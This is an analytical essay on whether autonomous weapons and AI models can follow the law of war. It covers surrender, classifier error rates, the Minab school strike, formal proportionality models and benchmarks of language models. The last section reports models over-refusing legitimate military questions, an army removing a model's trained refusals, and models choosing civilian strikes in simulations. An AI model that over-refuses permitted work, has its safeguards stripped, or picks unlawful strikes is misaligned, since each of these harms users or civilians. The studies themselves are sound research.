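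Sparrow examines several ways around the problem. An operator could approve every attack, but the weapon would no longer be autonomous and would be useless without a communications link. An army could let the weapon attack only uncrewed machines, troops who are firing, or enemy weapons rather than people. But troops would soon learn to stop firing when it came near, and a strike on an artillery piece can kill its crew. Soldiers could carry electronic surrender beacons, but most insurgents would not have them, and a soldier whose beacon broke might be unable to surrender.

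Sparrow thinks the best option is to confine these weapons to kinds of fighting where surrender is easy to recognise. Tank crews typically surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and standing on or beside the vehicle. A submarine can surface and fly a white flag. Air-to-air combat, by contrast, has no widely agreed way to surrender.

For weapons that still cannot recognise surrender reliably, Sparrow distinguishes a "tight leash" from a "long leash". A weapon on a tight leash strikes soon after launch, at one of a few targets already under observation, so the person who launches it can check for surrender. A heavy torpedo may run for up to forty minutes, and if the target ship surrenders in that time, its destruction is a tragedy but not a crime. A weapon on a long leash might search a wide area for days. When it attacks, no person has checked whether the target has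 surrendered, and the weapon can't check either. Sparrow suggests that launching it may breach the duty to take precautions and may come close to an order to leave no survivors, which the law forbids. How close it comes depends on whether that ban requires armies to safeguard the chance to surrender or only forbids them to deny it deliberately. On either reading, commanders can reduce the risk without better software by shortening the time between launch and impact.

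### Why an accurate classifier can mostly flag civilians

When fighters are rare, most of the people flagged as fighters by even an accurate classifier can be civilians. In an invented example, a drone watches 1,000 people in a town, of whom 20 are fighters and 980 are civilians. Its classifier identifies 95% of each group correctly, so it flags 19 of the fighters but also 49 civilians (5% of 980). Only 28% of the 68 people it flags are fighters.

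In general, let p be the share of fighters in the population, s the share of fighters that the classifier flags and f the share of civilians that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged people who are fighters is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

which here is 0.019 / 0.068, or about 0.28. When p is small, the mistakes about civilians swamp the correct results.

A designer can raise the certainty that the weapon requires before it flags anyone. The first row of this table repeats the example, and the other two show invented results for stricter thresholds:

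| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Fighters missed | Civilians flagged | Share of those flagged who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19 | 1 | 49 | 28% |
| Stricter | 14 | 6 | 5 | 74% |
| Very strict | 8 | 12 | 1 | 89% |

If the weapon attacks everyone it flags, moving from the first row to the last spares 48 civilians and lets 11 more fighters escape. These figures don't determine which row is acceptable. Some of the escaped fighters may go on to kill people, so commanders will feel pressure to loosen the threshold.

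A second look would help a lot if its errors were independent of those in the first. With the original threshold, it would then leave about 18 fighters and two or three civilians. But a spade that resembles a rifle in one frame will probably resemble one in the next, so the real gain would be smaller.

The same classifier looks excellent in an armed column of 900 fighters and 100 civilians. It would flag 855 fighters and 5 civilians, so over 99% of those flagged would be fighters. This supports the objection in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024) that the critics treat reliability as a simple measure that is easy to derive. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to reassuring figures. A requirement of 88% overall accuracy, like the one in the simulated weapon described earlier, would be of little use in the invented town, where a program that labelled everyone a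 civilian would be 98% accurate.

### Recognition in field conditions

Tests suggest that 95% is generous for software in unfamiliar surroundings. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight publicly available families of detection model on 80 videos from military sites in France and Norway. The footage included snow, rain, small distant objects and targets partly hidden by trees. The best model approached an average precision of 30%. This score falls when software misses objects or raises false alarms, so it does not mean the model was right 30% of the time.

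The task was also much easier than distinction, because the models only had to find people and vehicles, and the researchers put tanks and family cars in the same class. None of the models had trained on military images, though an army would presumably train its own. The team concludes that training on military images is still crucial.

Training on the right kind of object may not be enough, because software can learn to rely on the background instead. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle*, tested neural networks on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. One network identified 96.8% of vehicles correctly in the kinds of scene it had trained on, but only 22.8% in new scenes. Shaya then blacked out the vehicles to test how much the background mattered. When the training and test images came from the same scenes, a network given only the background still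 identified the right type 63.3% of the time, against 2.5% by chance. It had learned which vehicles appeared on which patch of ground. In new scenes the background misled the network, and hiding it raised accuracy to 30.8%.

Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from those used in training. It averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. In another test, the training data included images from the test angle for most vehicle types but not for a few. The network mostly misclassified vehicles of those few types as types with more complete training data. On a battlefield, a similar error could cause an unfamiliar lorry to be classified as a military one that was in the training data.

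*AegisBench* (2026), a test of software that searches for missing people from the air, warns that human supervision helps only when errors are visible. If the software mistakes a tree for a person and draws a box around it, an operator can question the box. But if the software misses a person, nothing prompts the operator to look there. In an attack, that person might be a civilian whom the weapon left out of its estimate of the harm.

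### A weapon that only recognises reasons to stop

Because general recognition is so hard, the Australian researchers Galliott and Scholz (2018) propose a much smaller task in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*. They call their design MinAI, short for "minimally-just" AI, and contrast it with "maximally-just" systems such as Arkin's governor. People choose the target through the normal military process. Software in the weapon then looks for a short list of protected things, including the red cross emblem, known hospitals and religious sites, and signs of surrender. If one turns up unexpectedly in the target area, the weapon holds fire despite its order.

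This design is attractive because its errors are less dangerous. If a MinAI missile fails to detect a red cross, it strikes as an ordinary missile would. If it detects one that isn't there, the army loses a shot. It never selects a person to attack, so the false alarms in the invented town would lead to missed strikes rather than deaths. The main danger is that planners who trust the software might check their targets less carefully. The software could also be added to existing guided weapons, so armies could benefit without fielding autonomous ones.

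Galliott and Scholz report no tests of a prototype. The closest evidence concerns Athena AI, an Australian product that advises people on targets. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge*, its co-founder Stephen Bornstein describes a "wave-off" function for cases such as a civilian entering the strike radius. He says the software led to faster and more lawful decisions in an exercise assessed by Australian government scientists, but he gives no figures and has a commercial interest in the product. In the cadet experiment, however, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues added mock labels like Athena's to some of the clips, and the labels had no significant effect on whether the cadets chose correctly. Some labels were deliberately wrong, and many cadets said they stopped trusting the rest after spotting a mistake. The experiment tested advice to people, whereas a MinAI weapon would stop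 by itself.

One objection is that an enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz answer that this is already perfidy, and that planners could check suspicious sites against the Red Cross's own records. They add that the weapon stops an attack only when it detects an emblem its planners did not expect, so one they already knew to be false would not protect the building.

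Someone could also tamper with an emblem so that software misreads it. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which markings that imitated wear and tear made a neural network read stop signs as speed-limit signs every time. Another team found that standard detectors recognised the same signs every time. The first team had given its network perfectly cropped pictures, which a weapon in flight would not have. Galliott and Scholz accept that the question needs more research.

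A bigger problem is that most civilians have no emblem, so a MinAI weapon would not spare a family in a car or a crowd at a market. *A next generation protective emblem* proposes markings that machines could read at several frequencies, which could help hospitals and ambulances but not civilians without emblems. For surrender, MinAI also has every difficulty that Sparrow describes, including the soldier who raises his hands only until the drone has gone. The design is therefore most convincing for fixed medical sites with clear markings.

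### The school in Minab

Recognition can also fail long before a weapon's sensors detect anything. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children, and notes that reports range up to 175.

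The basic error seems to have been an outdated intelligence file. The site had changed, but the military had not adequately updated the file, according to Chennamkulath (2026) in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. CNN reported that US personnel ignored warnings that information in the database was old, according to Vaso Sgourdou (2026) in HuffPost Greece. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI goes further than this, since AI was only one of the causes listed and the Pentagon had published no finding.

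Artemy Kalinin (2026) reports in the Ukrainian magazine Focus that the AI system was Maven. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

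Much is still unknown. Maven may have proposed the school as a target, passed on an entry that people had written years before, or sped up the work so much that nobody checked. The military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members, but had not released the results when The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* appeared in July. The results were still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

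Maven advises people, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon, but the same mistake would cause one to fail. A governor with a correct rule against attacking schools would find no school in the record and allow the attack. A high certainty threshold would not help either, because the missile would have correctly identified the building in its orders. MinAI might have stopped the strike if its list of protected places came from a separate and more current source, but its emblem detector would probably have found nothing, since schools rarely display a protective emblem.

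Programmers could fairly easily build a filter that rejects any target whose record nobody has checked recently. But if CNN's account is right, the people planning the strike had been warned about the age of the data and went ahead, so the filter would have helped only if they could not override it.

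## Turning legal rules and the weighing of civilian harm into code

Even if a weapon's sensors and databases were always right about which building was a school, who was fighting and who had surrendered, its programmers would still have to put the law into a form that software can apply. Arkin and colleagues expected little trouble with this, but Kevin Schieman, of the US Military Academy at West Point, thinks people underestimate the task because following rules comes so easily to them. In *LAWS and the Law* (2022), he assumes that an acceptable autonomous weapon must at least follow the laws of war, and examines what that would require. He finds that laws are of different kinds, that their words are vague and depend on context, and that applying one law usually means reasoning about many others.

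### Rules of different kinds

A computer instruction specifies an exact condition and an exact action. Schieman's example is "If the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right", and anyone who understands this knows how to apply it. A moral principle such as not harming others is so abstract that it covers war, sport and quarrels between small children. Most laws fall between these extremes. They are more complex than computer instructions and far more numerous than moral principles, and some forbid actions while others require or permit them.

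The laws of war also vary in how specific they are. A weapon could obey the ban on chemical weapons by checking its own munitions against a list. The duty to warn civilians before an attack that may affect them is less definite, because it doesn't apply when a warning would ruin the attack. The duty to take constant care to spare civilians doesn't specify any particular action. A format like the governor's, in which every prohibition is a condition that is either true or false, works well for the ban on chemical weapons but can hardly express the duty of constant care.

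Soldiers cope with this mixture without thinking about it, but a programmer has to make every difference explicit. This is probably the least serious of Schieman's difficulties, because the governor's database already labels its rules by type and origin, and adding more labels would mostly just take more work.

### Words that depend on context

Laws use ordinary language, and some depend almost entirely on one vague word. Schieman's example is Article 57(4) of Additional Protocol I, which requires armed forces at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. The rule could be very strict or forbid almost nothing, depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets. Schieman cites psychological research which found that people use the word to mean attentive to social norms and to the particular situation, so its meaning may well differ between communities.

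If a bus stops beside a parked fuel lorry that a drone is about to attack, waiting ten minutes for the bus to leave is plainly reasonable. The same wait may not be reasonable if the target is a rocket launcher that will fire in two minutes. A programmer could define a reasonable precaution as a wait of up to ten minutes, and software could apply that definition. But the software would be following a new rule written by the programmer, and that rule could give the wrong answer for the launcher.

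Armies can reduce this problem by defining terms in their rules of engagement, as they do for human soldiers. The definitions work for the situations their drafters foresaw.

### Rules that depend on other rules

Article 23(b) of the 1907 Hague Regulations forbids soldiers "to kill or wound treacherously" members of the enemy nation or army. These words do not mention assassination, but lawyers have generally read them as banning it in wartime. A 1956 US Army manual included that interpretation and also prohibited putting a price on an enemy's head. A machine that had only the article's text would lack these interpretations. Interpretations also change over the years, so programmers might have to revise a rule in the database even if nobody had amended the treaty.

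Rules can also conflict. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects medical vehicles that carry the red cross or red crescent. Schieman reports that rules of engagement in counter-insurgency campaigns have often let soldiers fire on unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that seemed to be giving life-saving care, because insurgents used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence after a fight. He thinks the permission was legally defensible but hard to reconcile with the Convention's purpose of helping the wounded. A wounded man in an unmarked vehicle may also be hors de combat (out of the fight). A soldier deciding whether to fire has to consider the emblem rule, the protection of the wounded, the orders and the enemy's habits together.

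This is the most damaging of the three difficulties for a design like Arkin's, because every rule programmers add may change how the others should apply. Schieman does not call it impossible to overcome, since humans manage it, and he acknowledges that machines may do so sooner than anyone expects.

Schieman also considers whether a weapon might learn from examples to act lawfully without following rules at all. He has some sympathy for the idea, but argues that such a machine would learn only an approximation of the ban on targeting civilians, and nobody could inspect it to find out how close the approximation was. The governor's rules are written rather than learned, so this objection does not address them.

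### The proportionality rule

The proportionality rule uses a vague word, "excessive", and depends heavily on context. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, prohibits an attack if the deaths, injuries and property damage that civilians can be expected to suffer from it, taken singly or together, "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck conclude in their study of customary law that the rule binds all parties in civil wars as well as wars between states.

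The proportionality rule applies to what the attacker expects. A commander who has good reason to think a warehouse is empty does not break the rule if a family is sheltering inside, but one who expects a bomb to kill forty civilians for a trivial gain does, even if the bomb fails to explode. According to the ICRC, incidental harm to civilians is lawful only if the attackers did not expect it to be excessive and took all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce it. The ICRC adds that doubts about specific attacks arise regularly.

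Deciding whether civilian harm is "excessive" means comparing deaths, injuries and ruined homes with ground gained, time won or confusion among the enemy. These have no common unit, and the treaty doesn't say how to convert one into the other. Even civilian harm alone is hard to add up. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, observe that every commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, but it is much less clear whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians in it. If the enemy's high command were meeting in either building, equally reasonable commanders might disagree about whether to attack.

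Lawyers weigh military advantage against civilian harm by asking what value a reasonable attacker would have placed on each in the same circumstances. Two commanders can therefore reach opposite conclusions and both act lawfully. This works for people, who can explain their decisions to a court afterwards, but a program needs a single procedure that produces one answer.

The military advantage also depends on plans that no sensor can detect. Bombing a bridge may give a large advantage if it convinces the enemy that an invasion is coming there when it is actually coming elsewhere. Several governments have declared that they measure the advantage over "an attack as a whole". *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) discusses this notion as part of the rule's context. The words "concrete and direct" exclude vague hopes of shortening the war, but they still leave much to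 judgment.

### One strike and two verdicts

In an invented example, an enemy ammunition depot stands beside a pumping station that supplies a town of 20,000 people. A strike would destroy both. It would probably kill three civilians, seriously injure ten and leave the town without clean water for a month. It would also leave the enemy's guns short of shells for a week.

Two officers, A and B, accept all these predictions and agree to call the harm excessive if it scores more points than the military advantage. They disagree only about how bad it is for a town to have to boil its water for a month. Officer A regards that as a hardship, but Officer B considers it worse because of the risk to infants and hospital patients.

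| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Three deaths, at 10 points each | 30 | 30 |
| Ten serious injuries, at 2 points each | 20 | 20 |
| A month without clean water | 10 | 50 |
| Total civilian harm | 60 | 100 |
| Military advantage | 80 | 80 |
| Harm divided by advantage | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Verdict | Lawful | Unlawful |

Both weightings are defensible, and no further fact about the depot or the town would settle the matter.

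The wider plan can change both verdicts. If the officers' army plans to attack in that sector during the week when the enemy lacks shells, the advantage might be worth 120 points. The ratios then fall to 0.50 and 0.83, and both officers approve. If a ceasefire starts in two days, the advantage might be worth only 40 points. The ratios then rise to 1.50 and 2.50, and both officers refuse.

Writing "excessive means a ratio above 1" into software also means almost nothing until someone fixes the scales for civilian harm and military advantage. If the officers had scored military advantage out of 200 instead of 100, the depot would have earned 160 points, and B's ratio would have dropped to 0.63 even though B's opinions were the same. The governor's harm table uses rough categories instead of arithmetic, but someone still had to decide which cells to block.

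### A formal model of a law-abiding device

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, who study law and computing in the Netherlands, have put the whole procedure into mathematical form. They present an early version in a workshop paper by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, and a fuller one in the 2023 article. They start from NATO's targeting procedure, the steps by which commanders choose targets and weapons, and extract the legal tests from it. Their imaginary device works as follows:

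1. From intelligence reports and the general situation, it lists the decisions open to it. A decision is a combination of target, weapon, ammunition and means of delivery.
2. It removes decisions that aim at civilians, civilian objects or people who are hors de combat.
3. It predicts the possible results of each remaining decision and how probable each one is, ignoring any result whose probability is below a threshold t.
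4. It scores each result for military advantage and for its effect on civilians. Narrower scores, such as ground gained or disruption of the enemy, feed into the score for advantage.
5. It multiplies each score by the probability of that result and adds up the products, which gives an expected score for each decision.
6. It puts every decision through five tests, and ranks those that pass all of them by military advantage.

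If IH is the expected incidental harm to civilians and MA the expected military advantage, the tests are these:

- Choice of target, from Article 57(3). If several targets offer a similar advantage, the device must choose the one that endangers civilians least.
- Proportionality. A decision is legal only if IH / MA ≤ p, where p is the highest ratio that is not excessive.
- Minimisation. The device must choose the decision with the lowest IH / MA.
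- Treaties. The decision must not involve a forbidden weapon, or a restricted weapon in forbidden circumstances.
- Goals. The decision must reach the minimum scores that the commander has set.

If no decision passes, the device does not attack. It repeats the process when new information arrives.

The two officers' dispute fits this model easily. With p set at 1, A's scores make the strike legal and B's make it illegal.

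The choice of t, the probability below which the device ignores an outcome, can greatly change the expected death count. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the strike ignites a chemical store and kills 500 people. That possibility adds five expected deaths, more than all the others together. If t is 2%, the device leaves those five deaths out of the sum.

The tests can also interfere with each other. Suppose the commander requires an advantage of at least 30 points, and the device has three options:

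| Option | Harm | Advantage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb the depot by day | 60 | 80 | 0.75 |
| Hit it with a small missile at night | 20 | 50 | 0.40 |
| Shell an empty trench | 0 | 5 | 0 |

A sensible commander would choose the missile. But shelling the trench has the lowest ratio, so only that option passes the minimisation test, and it fails the test of the commander's goals. No option passes all five tests, so the device holds fire. An option that used a banned weapon could block lawful ones in the same way. Engineers could remove unsuitable options before comparing ratios, but the description doesn't require this, since it lets the tests run side by side.

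The 2023 article also rewrites the proportionality test with a score for civilian well-being, which rises as harm falls. As printed, the new inequality would make an attack less acceptable as its military advantage grew. This is presumably a slip that a human lawyer would disregard, but a computer would apply the inequality as written.

### Who chooses the numbers

People supply every number that decides the outcome. The commander sets the goals. The scores can come from formulas that experts write or from machine learning, in which human annotators would score many possible results and software would learn to predict the scores for new ones. Neither paper gives a value for p.

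Zurek and colleagues say that the main difficulty lies in scoring advantage and harm, not in the tests, and they call the scoring the most controversial part of their approach. They assume that a module for distinction exists, but accept that it would be hard to build for tasks such as recognising who is taking a direct part in hostilities. They make no claims about technical implementation or about which weapons might use the design. The commander remains legally responsible whatever the device does. They leave open whether a machine is under human control because humans once labelled its training data.

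An earlier working paper by Zurek, Taylor Woodcock and others, *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022), presents a model for weighing civilian harm against military advantage that would advise commanders instead of replacing them. It too raises the problems of explaining the model's result and reconciling it with the standard of the reasonable commander.

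In the 2023 design, the legal tests are explicit so that investigators can check them afterwards, but the scoring may use neural networks that nobody can fully explain. Zurek and colleagues defend this by arguing that commanders could not explain their own weightings in fine detail either. That is true, but the scoring needs transparency more than the tests do. An investigator could confirm that 0.75 is less than 1 and still not learn why a month without clean water scored 10.

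The model does support a smaller claim, that a device could compare ways of destroying a target once a human has chosen it and decided that destroying it is worth some risk. If each way brings the same military advantage, the device only has to rank the harms. It can often do that without a common scale, because five deaths are better than ten on any weighting. Zurek and colleagues allow for this use, in which a commander performs the other tests and delegates only the minimisation of harm to a drone.

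### Formalisation since 2025

More recent work has not supplied the missing scale. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) turns the law on targeting into measures of how language models behave in simulated military decisions. Some requirements convert fairly directly, such as the rule that an attack must have a specific military objective. The benchmark draws on military practice to set its thresholds for acceptable civilian harm. That is a reasonable way to build a test, but it measures agreement with what armies have done, which may not have been lawful.

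*Law at the Speed of AI*, a 2026 proposal for machine-executable legal clauses, gives the strongest practical reason for trying to turn the law into code. A military system may lose its communications link, act faster than a commander can intervene, and operate alongside the systems of allied forces. To apply the law in those conditions, it must have the law built in. That need is real, but it does not make proportionality any easier to express in code.

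### The argument for judgement that no algorithm captures

Some lawyers, including the legal scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos, think the attempt is a mistake in principle. In *Double elevation* (*Leiden Journal of International Law*, 2020), Kalpouzos argues that military technology has long served a wish to rise above both the enemy and oneself. It creates physical and moral distance from the enemy. The wish to rise above oneself comes from seeing humanity as the cause of inhumanity and hoping that removing human beings will make war more humane. Arkin's case for robots without fear or anger closely fits this second wish.

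Kalpouzos connects both kinds of distance to the mechanisation of judgement. He argues that if lawyers accept that legal judgement can be reduced to an algorithm, the law serves mechanisation when it should restrain it. He draws on an old philosophical criticism of artificial intelligence, which warns of an impoverished intelligence rather than an all-knowing one. Its best-known proponent is Hubert Dreyfus, who held that skilled people mostly respond to a situation as a whole rather than working through rules. Kalpouzos finds little help in debates about whether autonomous weapons are compatible with existing law, or in calls to ban "killer robots". He wants a law of war that includes subjectivity, emotion and imagination, and that values "situated judgement", the judgement of someone who is in the situation and has to respond to it.

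The pumping station may illustrate his point. Officer B gave the water supply 50 points after thinking about infants and hospital patients. A machine that uses that number does not repeat his reasoning when the next town turns out to have a dialysis clinic or a cholera outbreak. Programmers could add both to the list of harms, but only after someone had thought of them.

The argument is persuasive about what a fixed formula leaves out, but weaker as a claim about every possible algorithm. Software that draws on many sources might well connect a broken pump with a dialysis clinic, perhaps sooner than a tired officer would. Emotion and imagination can also mislead, as the anger of troops in Iraq suggests. Kalpouzos is mainly describing what the law of war ought to be, which does not show how often a machine would give a worse answer than a person would.

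### The numbers that commanders already use

The obvious reply to Kalpouzos is that armies already put numbers on civilian harm, and if a commander may consult those numbers, a machine may use them too. US planners have used software, one version of which was nicknamed "Bugsplat", to estimate how many people a strike would kill, along with tables of how many civilians are likely to be in an area. They have also used a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needs a superior's approval. The value was sometimes zero, and in the 2003 Iraq war it was reportedly thirty. The Pentagon had dropped cut-off values from its doctrine by 2018, although few details are public.

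This shows that numbers already have a place in proportionality decisions, but the cut-off value only determined who made them. If the estimate was thirty-one deaths, the decision went to someone more senior, who still had to judge whether the attack was worth it. An estimate of twenty-nine did not make the attack lawful, and the commander was still supposed to weigh it. In the formal model, by contrast, a ratio on the right side of p settles whether the attack is proportionate, and nobody reviews the result before the weapon fires.

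Kalpouzos himself says that autonomous weapons intensify an old tendency, so the history does not count against him. Markus Gunneflo and Gregor Noll go further, and their argument implies that the law helped prepare for its own automation. They argue that legal reasoning about proportionality already worked as a kind of decision support before computers, and that it combines easily with AI because both rest on cost-benefit analysis.

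The existing numbers may also have done harm. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* traces the habit of quantification to the Vietnam War, when American officials scored the security of villages with a computerised system that relied on subjective and sometimes manipulated reports. The article warns that over-reliance on computer models may displace the judgement that proportionality requires and make civilian harm seem normal. A cut-off of thirty deaths can become an anchor that makes twenty seem modest. Damage estimates also tend to omit secondary explosions and longer-term effects, such as the loss of clean water. HCSS (2025), a research institute in The Hague, similarly warns that AI tools which advise commanders "may reduce proportionality assessments to mere numerical computations". Both works argue from how people tend to treat numbers, and neither reports an experiment that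 measures the effect on proportionality decisions. But the danger they describe is greater for an autonomous weapon, which can only apply numbers mechanically.

A more cautious design would use the same logic as the cut-off value. Programmers could give the weapon the whole range of weightings that reasonable commanders might hold, and let it attack only if the harm is acceptable on all of them. It would not bomb the depot, because the harm is unacceptable on B's weighting, but it could refer the question to a person if it had a communications link. The army would lose some lawful attacks, and somebody would still have to decide which commanders count as reasonable, though that is much easier to agree on than a single value of p.

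The range would not protect the town from an outdated estimate of the advantage. If the commander enters 120 points because an offensive is due, and the two sides agree a ceasefire an hour after launch, a drone without a link will keep using 120. Even B's weighting will then let it attack. A short interval between launch and impact, which Sparrow's analysis supports as a safeguard for surrender, would help here too.

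## Training general-purpose AI models to respect the laws of war

A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can respond to situations that no programmer foresaw. Its developers train it to predict text from an enormous number of documents, rather than writing the law into a database. They then train it further so that it tends to give answers they approve of. In one common method, people rate the model's answers and the developers train it towards the higher-rated ones. In another, called Constitutional AI, the model drafts answers, criticises and revises them in light of written principles, and then learns from the revised versions.

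This training produces a tendency to respond in certain ways, which is spread across billions of numbers called weights. A lawyer can read the governor's rule on cultural property but can't read a language model's weights to learn how it will treat a mosque. Developers have to test the model on many cases and hope that it behaves similarly in others. Schieman's objection to learned rules, that nobody could inspect how closely they match the law, applies fully here.

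Armies are likely to use general-purpose models for planning before they put them in drones. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* describes Thunderforge, a US programme in which language models draft operations plans and orders under human supervision. A model in that role could help an officer with an unlawful request, or propose an unlawful attack unprompted.

### Refusing unlawful requests

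Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, wrote 322 explicit requests for help in breaking the 161 rules of customary law identified by the ICRC. One was a request for ways to disguise fighters as civilians. The team gave the requests to eight models and used votes from three language models to decide whether each answer was a refusal and whether it explained why. The team then repeated the test, adding a list of acts forbidden by humanitarian and human rights law and an instruction to mention the law where relevant.

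| Model | Refused | Not refused, out of 322 | Refused with an explanation | Refused with an explanation after the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 0 | 25% | 98% |
| o3-mini | 99.1% | 3 | 8% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 4 | 36% | 92% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.8% | 4 | 80% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.0% | 16 | 56% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.5% | 21 | 74% | 86% |
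| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2% | 22 | 35% | 59% |
| Mistral Large | 88.8% | 36 | 70% | 93% |

The prompts were blatant, so these rates probably overstate the models' performance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a perfect score, was also overcautious. It answered only 65.5% of harmless prompts, many of which an army would want answered, such as how its troops can distinguish themselves from civilians. The added instruction, a few paragraphs of text, raised that figure to 94.4% without retraining.

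One prompt asked for a drone program that would find hospitals and call a function to launch a missile. The models objected, but some still wrote part of the code. Mavi and colleagues suspect that technical language makes models more likely to comply. They cite earlier research in which several models complied with harmful requests they had otherwise refused when the requests were rewritten in the past tense.

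*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) calls these refusals encouraging but fragile. It suggests that developers could make lawful refusal part of a model's self-concept, so that the refusals persist in unfamiliar situations. This is only a hypothesis, and the paper says researchers would still have to check whether the model was faking good behaviour.

Some military users complain that models refuse too much. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on legitimate military questions developed by veterans of the US Army and special forces. The rate of outright refusal was as high as 98.2%. The researchers then modified one military model so that it answered 66.5 percentage points more of the questions, while its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of only 2%. An army that controls a model's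 weights can therefore remove much of its trained reluctance to answer with little loss of performance on other military tasks. Because the questions were legitimate, the result does not show how often the modified model would assist a war crime.

Models seem to know the rules fairly well. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 20 models on military rules, and average accuracy ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. No model refused more than 1.7% of the questions, but the refused questions tended to be about serious matters, such as when troops may open fire or how to handle detainees.

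### Choosing targets in simulated wars

GPT-4o refused nearly all the unlawful requests and scored well on the rules, yet it attacked civilian targets in about a third of the simulated wars in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. Each of the three models played 30 simulations. In each simulation, one model played six invented countries in an aerial conflict over 14 turns. Each country chose three actions per turn from a menu of 30, which included five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power facilities, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

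| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Nobody ordered the models to attack civilians, and the hospital was labeled as one in the menu of actions, so a failure to recognize the target cannot explain these strikes. Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 choices, and even Llama chose a civilian target only about 1.4% of the time. But a low rate per decision can still make an unlawful attack likely over a whole campaign.

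The strikes also became more harmful as the wars went on. Among strikes on civilian and dual-use targets, the average number of expected civilian deaths rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Researchers would miss this increase if they tested a model by asking each question only once.

The study has clear limits. Half the options on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and the casualty figures came from a few historical attacks on each type of target. Strikes on dual-use targets can be lawful. The study also has no human baseline, so it cannot show whether officers would have done better.

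*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic cases, adapting 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945 and replacing country names with labels such as "Nation A". The team tested nine models in January and February 2026, asking them to recommend a course of action. Military lawyers wrote checklists of what the law required, and three language models used these to score the answers.

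| Model | Scenarios refused | Lawful recommendations | Legal constraints recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% | 92% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18% | 89% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 85% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3% | 79% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5% | 76% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1% | 39% | 30% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 2% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 31% | 25% |

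Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites for 27%. The strongest models tended to go wrong in subtle cases, such as weighing civilian harm against several military goals at once. The three smallest models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects them. Models that recognised more of the constraints complied more often, which suggests the models mostly overlooked the law rather than knowingly breaking it.

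Li and colleagues go further than their figures allow when they conclude that refusal has nothing to do with compliance. The three models with the most lawful recommendations also refused the most scenarios. But the refusals do look arbitrary. All three models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet region, where the violence was similar. Since the country names had been removed, the models presumably recognised the Arab-Israeli conflict from other details.

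The small models matter because they are the most likely to fit on a drone. Engineers can shrink a model further by storing its weights less precisely, but in tests this made legal compliance much worse. At the strongest compression, Llama 3.2 3B's share of lawful recommendations fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. Even then, the model took about 17 seconds per decision on a gaming laptop, far longer than the five seconds the researchers allowed for urgent decisions.

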